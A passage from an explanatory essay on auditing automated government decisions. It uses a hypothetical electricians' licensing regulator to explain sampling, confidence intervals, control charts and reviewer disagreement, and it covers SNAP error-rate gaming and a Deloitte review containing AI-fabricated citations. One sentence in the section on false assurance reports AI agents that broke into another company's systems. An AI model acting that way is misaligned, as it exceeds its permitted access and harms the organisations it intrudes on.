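Eight of the inspectors general sued. The government argued that the Constitution gives the president executive power, including the power to remove officials who exercise it, and that Congress cannot make him wait or give reasons before removing them. A democratic argument for this view is that voters can hold a president responsible for the executive branch only if he controls it. The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on the leaders of expert agencies, which Caputo recounts, has since strengthened the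 government's general position.

In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate the inspectors general because the president could give the required notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. The notice rule therefore gives Congress a month to object but does not protect anyone's job. An inspector general preparing a critical report on a tool the president favours would know this, even without a threat.

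When an inspector general is dismissed, the office's career auditors carry on under an acting chief. Congress could make their work harder to stop by requiring audits of AI tools at fixed intervals and setting dates for publishing the results. It could also require agencies to send copies of their prompts, outputs and test results to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose head only Congress can remove. GAO would then have the evidence to finish any audit that a new inspector general dropped.

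## Testing a regulator's automated decisions year after year

Regular audits can show whether a system is improving only if the auditor measures the same things each time. Suppose a regulator's software makes 40,000 decisions a year about electricians' licences. It approves 36,000 applications, refuses 3,600 and revokes 400 licences. An auditor wants to know how many of these decisions are wrong and whether that number is rising.

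Tests before launch cannot answer either question. Most such tests take place in controlled conditions unlike real use, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a US government report mainly about generative AI. Experts at the workshops behind the report also described a lack of trusted standards for monitoring systems in use, and how often to monitor remains an open question. The auditor therefore has to choose a method and justify it.

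### Systems, criteria and records

The auditor starts with a list of every program that affects a licence and checks the list against software contracts and the steps an application goes through. One program may read certificates, another may search for convictions and a third may issue the decision. A mistake in any of them can cause a wrong refusal.

Next, the auditor publishes the criteria before seeing any results. For the electricians, a decision is wrong if the law, applied to the true facts, required a different outcome. The auditor separately counts decisions with the right outcome but inadequate reasons or a missing legal step, the fault in Australia's benefit cancellations. It also states in advance how large a change would matter, such as one percentage point, so that nobody can choose a convenient threshold afterwards.

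A new definition can change an error rate even if the decisions stay the same. The error rate for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, the US food-aid scheme, is the total of overpayments and underpayments as a share of all the benefits that states pay. In 2012 the federal agency in charge raised the largest error it ignored from $25 to $50. A 2015 audit by the US Department of Agriculture's Office of Inspector General listed this change among the policies that had contributed to falling error rates. An auditor with a good reason to change a definition should publish the rate under both versions for at least a year.

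For each decision, the auditor needs the date, the data the software received, the result it produced, the software version and any change an official made. The records may omit some decisions. If 39,600 people paid an application fee but the regulator supplies records of only 38,800 applications, the missing 800 might include the worst failures.

The records might also be false. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated a developer who passed off a model's answer to one case as its answer to another. A detector given only the final yes or no did no better than chance, but it improved with more access to the model's internal workings. For estimating the gap between two groups, extra test cases usually helped more than internal access. The experiments used small models built for the purpose, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere, but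 they suggest that the electricians' auditor should spend most of the budget on reviewing more cases and rerun some on a working copy of the software to confirm that the records are genuine.

### The re-decision sample

A re-decision sample is a random sample of past cases that qualified people decide again without seeing the system's answer, because someone who knows that the software refused an application may look for reasons to agree. The auditor draws the sample after the regulator has made the original decisions, so nobody can take special care over the chosen cases.

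Reviewers also have to check the facts. If the software misread a college certificate, the file will appear to justify a refusal until someone contacts the college.

The United States has long done something similar for unemployment benefits. Each state takes weekly samples that total between 360 and 480 payments a year, plus 150 denials of each of three types, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. Investigators collect information from claimants, employers and others, then work out what the state should have decided. They know whether the state paid or denied the claim, so the review is not blind, but it shows that yearly sampling is practical.

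The U.S. Department of Labor's *ET Handbook No. 395, 5th Edition* traces the programme to a study of six metropolitan areas in 1979 and 1980, which found error rates well above those previously reported. National data on payments begin in 1988, but the programme did not start sampling denials until August 2001, so for 13 years it could not detect wrongful denials.

The electricians' auditor measures both kinds of error from the start. The first year's random sample of 400 contains 360 approvals, 36 refusals and four revocations. Reviewers find 20 errors, 14 in approvals and six in refusals, for an overall error rate of 5 per cent. The rate is about 4 per cent for approvals but 17 per cent for refusals.

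### How many cases are enough

A different random sample would have given a slightly different rate. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is:

[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

Here p is the error rate in the sample, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With 20 errors in 400 cases, the interval runs from about 3.3 to 7.6 per cent, so the regulator probably made between 1,300 and 3,000 wrong decisions that year. If the auditor repeated the sampling many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

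Agencies sometimes object that auditors looked at too small a share of cases. SNAP's managers complained that an audit by the USDA Office of Inspector General rested partly on 80 cases out of 8,936, less than 1 per cent. The Office replied that it had chosen the cases at random, so they represented the rest. When the population is large, the precision of an estimate depends much more on the number of cases sampled than on their share of the total. If 10 per cent of a sample of 80 contained errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate would run from roughly 5 to 19 per cent.

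In the second year, reviewers find 32 errors among another 400 electricians' cases, or 8 per cent. The standard error of the difference between the two years, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is:

√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400 + 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.0174

The rise is 3 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of 3 ± 1.96 × 1.74, or −0.4 to 6.4 points. The interval includes zero, so the rise is not yet statistically clear. If the true rate had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about one year in 12.

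The result is also not evidence that nothing changed. With 400 cases a year, the auditor has only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting a real rise from 5 to 8 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance, the number of cases needed each year is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,050

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the 80 per cent chance of detection. If each review takes two hours, 1,050 cases require 2,100 hours, which is more than one full-time reviewer works in a year.

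The auditor should still read the 32 files before deciding to wait for more data. If half of them involve the same misread certificate, the regulator can correct that fault now. Finding a common fault takes far fewer cases than measuring a trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that if a quarter of cases fail, 17 random checks have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. By the same calculation, a fault affecting 1 per cent of cases would need about 460 checks.

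### Rare decisions and small groups

The first year's sample contained only four revocations. If one revocation in ten were wrong, four random cases would include no errors about two thirds of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Yet a wrong revocation can end someone's livelihood. In the third year, the auditor therefore samples revocations and refusals much more heavily:

| Decision | All decisions | Sampled | Wrong in sample | Error rate | Estimated wrong decisions |
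|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 36,000 | 600 | 24 | 4% | 1,440 |
| Refusal | 3,600 | 300 | 45 | 15% | 540 |
| Revocation | 400 | 150 | 30 | 20% | 80 |
| Total | 40,000 | 1,050 | 99 | | 2,060 |

Dividing 99 by 1,050 would give a misleading error rate of 9.4 per cent, because the sample contains too many of the riskier decisions. The auditor instead weights each rate by that type's share of all decisions:

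0.90 × 4% + 0.09 × 15% + 0.01 × 20% = 5.15%

The rate is close to the first year's, so the second year's 8 per cent may have been partly due to chance. The auditor has also learned that about one revocation in five is wrong, which a purely random sample would probably have missed. This sample makes the overall rate slightly less precise, with a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points instead of 1.3.

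Sampling every category equally can make an overall estimate much less precise than sampling in proportion to category size. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped a language model's exam answers by how confident the model was, then estimated its accuracy from 200 human checks. The typical error was 4.6 percentage points when they checked equal numbers from each group and 2.5 when they sampled in proportion to group size. An auditor should oversample a category because its errors are severe or its error rate is worth knowing separately, not to make the numbers even.

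Comparing groups of people raises the same difficulty. Suppose 100 of the 400 people in the first year's sample trained abroad and the software got eight of their cases wrong, compared with 12 of the 300 for people who trained at home. The first group's error rate is twice as high, but the interval for the 4-point gap runs from about −2 to 10 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a gap, the auditor would need about 550 people from each group. The auditor could oversample people who trained abroad or combine several years, provided the regulator has the information to identify that group.

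### When reviewers disagree

Qualified reviewers sometimes disagree, so two people should decide each case independently. Suppose in the first year both reviewers considered 15 of the 400 decisions wrong and disagreed about 12 others. A senior panel then judged five of the 12 wrong, which gave the total of 20. The auditor should publish the 5 per cent error rate along with the range from 3.8 per cent, if none of the disputed decisions was wrong, to 6.8 per cent, if all were.

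The reviewers agreed on 97 per cent of cases, but nearly all the decisions were right, so they would have agreed on about 90 per cent even if each had picked 21 decisions at random to mark as wrong. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.97 − 0.90) ÷ (1 − 0.90), or about 0.7, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

The panel should record why the reviewers disagreed. One of them may have overlooked a document, which is easy to resolve. If the law allows either answer, the software's decision is not wrong, though the auditor can still check whether the software treats similar people alike. US unemployment investigators use a separate code for cases in which an appeals body overrules them and they still disagree, and they leave those cases out of the main overpayment rate.

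Reviewers' standards can also change, so a rise in the error rate from 5 to 8 per cent might mean only that this year's reviewers are stricter. To check, the auditor can mix 50 of last year's files into the new sample without telling the reviewers which they are.

### Drift and control charts

The electricians' software might start making more mistakes if the law recognises a new qualification, more applicants have trained abroad, a college changes the layout of its certificates, or a supplier updates the program. A yearly audit could take many months to detect the increase.

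A control chart plots results over time and signals an alarm when one falls outside set limits. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes the Shewhart chart, whose limits are typically three standard deviations from the normal level. Suppose that in the fourth year the auditor draws a random sample of 260 cases each quarter. If the error rate is at its usual 5 per cent, about 13 cases will be wrong, with a standard deviation of √(260 × 0.05 × 0.95), or 3.5. The upper limit is 13 + 3 × 3.5 = 23.5, so 24 or more errors would trigger an alarm.

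This works well for sudden failures but can miss a modest, lasting rise. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart can catch such a rise by adding up small excesses. If the error rate rose to 8 per cent, the auditor would expect about 21 errors a quarter rather than 13. The auditor therefore subtracts the midpoint, 17, from each quarter's count and keeps a running total, which is reset to zero whenever it would turn negative. The auditor raises an alarm if the total exceeds 14, or four standard deviations.

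| Quarter | Errors in 260 cases | Errors minus 17 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 22 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 21 | 4 | 11 |
| 4 | 22 | 5 | 16 |

No single quarter reaches 24, but the running total triggers an alarm in the fourth quarter. A lower threshold would give an earlier warning but also more false alarms.

The regulator can also monitor figures that need no human review. If refusals rise from 9 to 14 per cent of decisions in a week, someone should investigate immediately. But *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) cautions that detecting drift does not establish its cause or consequences. The extra refusals might be correct if, for example, a training college has just lost its accreditation.

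### Rerunning old cases

After an update, the auditor can run the old and new versions of the system on the same past applications. If the two versions give the same result for 970 of 1,000 applications, reviewers need to decide only the other 30. Suppose they find that the new version was wrong in 22 and the old version in eight. The update has added a net 14 errors per 1,000 decisions.

If the versions were equally good, a split as uneven as 22 to eight would occur less than 2 per cent of the time. Two separate samples of 1,000 cases would probably not have revealed the difference, because variation between applicants would have obscured it. The auditor has to work out the correct answers under current law, since a refusal that was right three years ago may now be wrong.

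Changes in the gap between groups are harder to measure. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) compared updated models with their original versions on the same cases. In one example, the original model treated two groups equally and the updated one had a gap of 5 percentage points. On average, an audit would have found an increase of only about 3 points, because sampling error made the original model appear unequal too. Averaging over more periods made the estimates more consistent but left them too low.

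The choice of statistical method also affected the conclusions. In 2,000 simulated audits, one way of calculating intervals led to 78 correct firm conclusions and three wrong ones. Another, applied to the same data, led to 376 correct and 43 wrong, including 13 false findings that the gap had narrowed. The auditor should therefore choose the method in advance and test it on simulated data with a known answer.

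Auditors can reuse a fixed set of old cases to help isolate the effect of a software update, and add new cases each year to see how the software handles current applicants. The regulator and its supplier should not use any of these cases to develop the update, because the software may then do better on them than on new applications.

### Effects that take years to appear

A licence can be legally correct and still fail to protect the public. Bad wiring may not cause a fire for years, and by then the regulator may have replaced both the software and the rules. The yearly sample of US unemployment claims cannot measure delayed effects like this, because it does not follow claimants' benefit histories after the week under review.

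The electricians' regulator could have officials decide a random 2,000 of its 39,600 applications each year without the software. Three and five years later, inspectors would examine work by electricians approved with and without the software, without knowing how each had been approved. Better materials or a change in building law would affect both groups, so a lasting difference between them would probably come from the method of approval.

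Fires are too rare to be a practical measure. If one electrician in 1,000 caused a fire within five years, detecting a rise to 1.5 in 1,000 would take about 78,000 electricians in each group. Dangerous wiring is more common. If inspectors found it in the work of 10 per cent of electricians in one group and 15 per cent in the other, detecting the difference would take about 680 in each group. The auditor should also check that the kinds of wiring fault it counts lead to fires.

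Some effects will remain uncertain. Ceross and Zhu warn that further assumptions are needed when outcomes are delayed or when decisions alter later outcomes. People the regulator refuses do no licensed work, so nobody can learn whether that work would have been safe. This is a form of the selective labels problem. The auditor can still publish early results, state their limits, and update them as more evidence arrives.

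### Following up recommendations

Each audit should begin with the recommendations from the last one. USDA rules allow six months to agree on a response to the Office of Inspector General's recommendations and another year to complete the work. The department lists recommendations that miss the second deadline in its annual financial report.

The auditor should test whether a correction worked instead of relying on the regulator's word. If the regulator says it has repaired its certificate reader, the auditor can rerun the applications the reader misread, along with others it had read correctly. The regulator also has to help people it has already harmed. Six wrong refusals in a sample of 36 imply about 600 among all 3,600, so reversing only those six would leave most of the wrong refusals in place.

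### False assurance and manipulation

A bad audit can make a faulty system look trustworthy. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) calls this "audit washing" and cites studies that found audits could comply with New York City's law on AI hiring tools without fully assessing bias. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) warns that companies might test only the measures on which they do well. Restrictions on an auditor can have a similar effect. Goyal and colleagues describe an outside investigation of OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems. The three researchers were limited to six days and seven agreed questions, and could not query the main model involved.

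The best reply is to publish results that are hard to mistake for a certificate. The auditor should report the rates of both kinds of error, with their uncertainty intervals, along with what the audit left out and any request the regulator refused. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns AI companies, similarly recommends stating how much confidence an audit justifies and checking systems continuously. A minister could still announce that the electricians' software is 95 per cent accurate without mentioning that one refusal in six was wrong, but anyone could point to the published figure.

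Regulators may also try to improve the score instead of the decisions. States review their own SNAP cases. Between 2004 and the 2015 audit, the federal government paid them over $220 million in bonuses, mostly for low error rates, and imposed almost $27 million in penalties. In all eight states that the USDA Office of Inspector General visited, consultants or review committees had found ways to reduce the number of reported errors. The official error rate for 2013 was 3.2 per cent, the lowest in the programme's history, but the office told the Senate that nobody could have confidence in the reported rate. Later reviews found that 42 of 53 state agencies had underreported errors, according to the Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*.

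This is a strong argument against letting a regulator review its own decisions, but a weaker one against sampling. If outsiders draw and review a random sample of real decisions, the regulator can improve its score mainly by making better decisions. The inspector general recommended that the federal agency or a third party review the SNAP cases. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, reports that states still review the cases first and federal staff recheck some of them. The electricians' auditor should also keep its fixed test cases secret, since the regulator could otherwise tune its software to them.

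### Political choices in the criteria

An error rate can conceal a judgement about whose interests matter more. Suppose the electricians' regulator can choose between two programs:

| | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals | Total errors | Total if a wrong approval counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 | 4,800 |
| Program B | 900 | 1,300 | 2,200 | 4,000 |

Program A makes fewer mistakes, but Program B is better if letting an unsafe electrician work is three times as bad as turning a safe one away. An auditor cannot use statistics to determine how much worse one mistake is than the other.

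Even a choice that looks technical can reverse a result. Ceross and Zhu examined models that predicted employment from US census records. When they counted every record equally, updating the models appeared to narrow a gap in errors between Black and white people by 0.7 percentage points. When they weighted the records by the number of people each represented, updating widened the gap by 0.5 points. The error rate for Black people rose under both methods.

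The software trades some errors against others whether or not anyone measures them, so dropping the criteria would not remove these choices. The legislature or the responsible minister should set the priorities publicly. The auditor can then report each type of error separately and show how the conclusion changes under other reasonable weights.

### Auditors who rely on AI

Auditors can make the same mistakes as the agencies they examine. Deloitte's 2025 review of Australia's automated penalties for job seekers cited academic papers that did not exist and included a fabricated quotation from a court judgment, Paoli (2025) reported. CFO Dive attributed the errors to AI and reported a refund of more than A$97,000 from a contract originally worth about A$440,000. Deloitte (2025) apologised to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) and admitted that "appropriate review and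 oversight processes were not followed". DEWR published a corrected version (*Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report*, 2025).

AI reviewers can also distort an error rate without inventing anything. Suppose an AI reviewer wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the correct decisions made by the electricians' regulator and accepts 40 per cent of the wrong ones. When the true error rate is 5 per cent, the AI marks 7.8 per cent of decisions wrong. If the true rate rises to 8 per cent, the AI's figure rises only to 9.4 per cent, just over half the real increase.

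The auditor can correct for this by having people check some of the AI's work, but the checking may take more effort than the AI saves. Choi and colleagues had language models judge one another's exam answers. On one set of questions, using an AI judge would have reduced the number of human checks needed in only six of 56 pairings of models, and on another set in none. In one pairing, the judge was right 84 per cent of the time, but correcting for its mistakes would have taken four times as many human checks as having people grade a sample of the answers without it.

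Adding more AI reviewers may not help much if they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families and found an average correlation between their errors of 0.391. The number of independent votes they provided was:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong about 9 per cent of the time. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but an auditor would have to test whether those mistakes are any more independent of one another.

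Auditors can still use AI. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method that combines AI judgements with human checks of randomly selected cases. In simulations, its estimates remained valid even when the AI judges were biased or made the same errors as each other, because validity depended on the random human checks. Better AI judges only reduced the number of checks needed. The electricians' auditor could therefore use AI to search all 40,000 files for suspicious patterns, but base the published error rate on a random sample of cases that people had decided for themselves.
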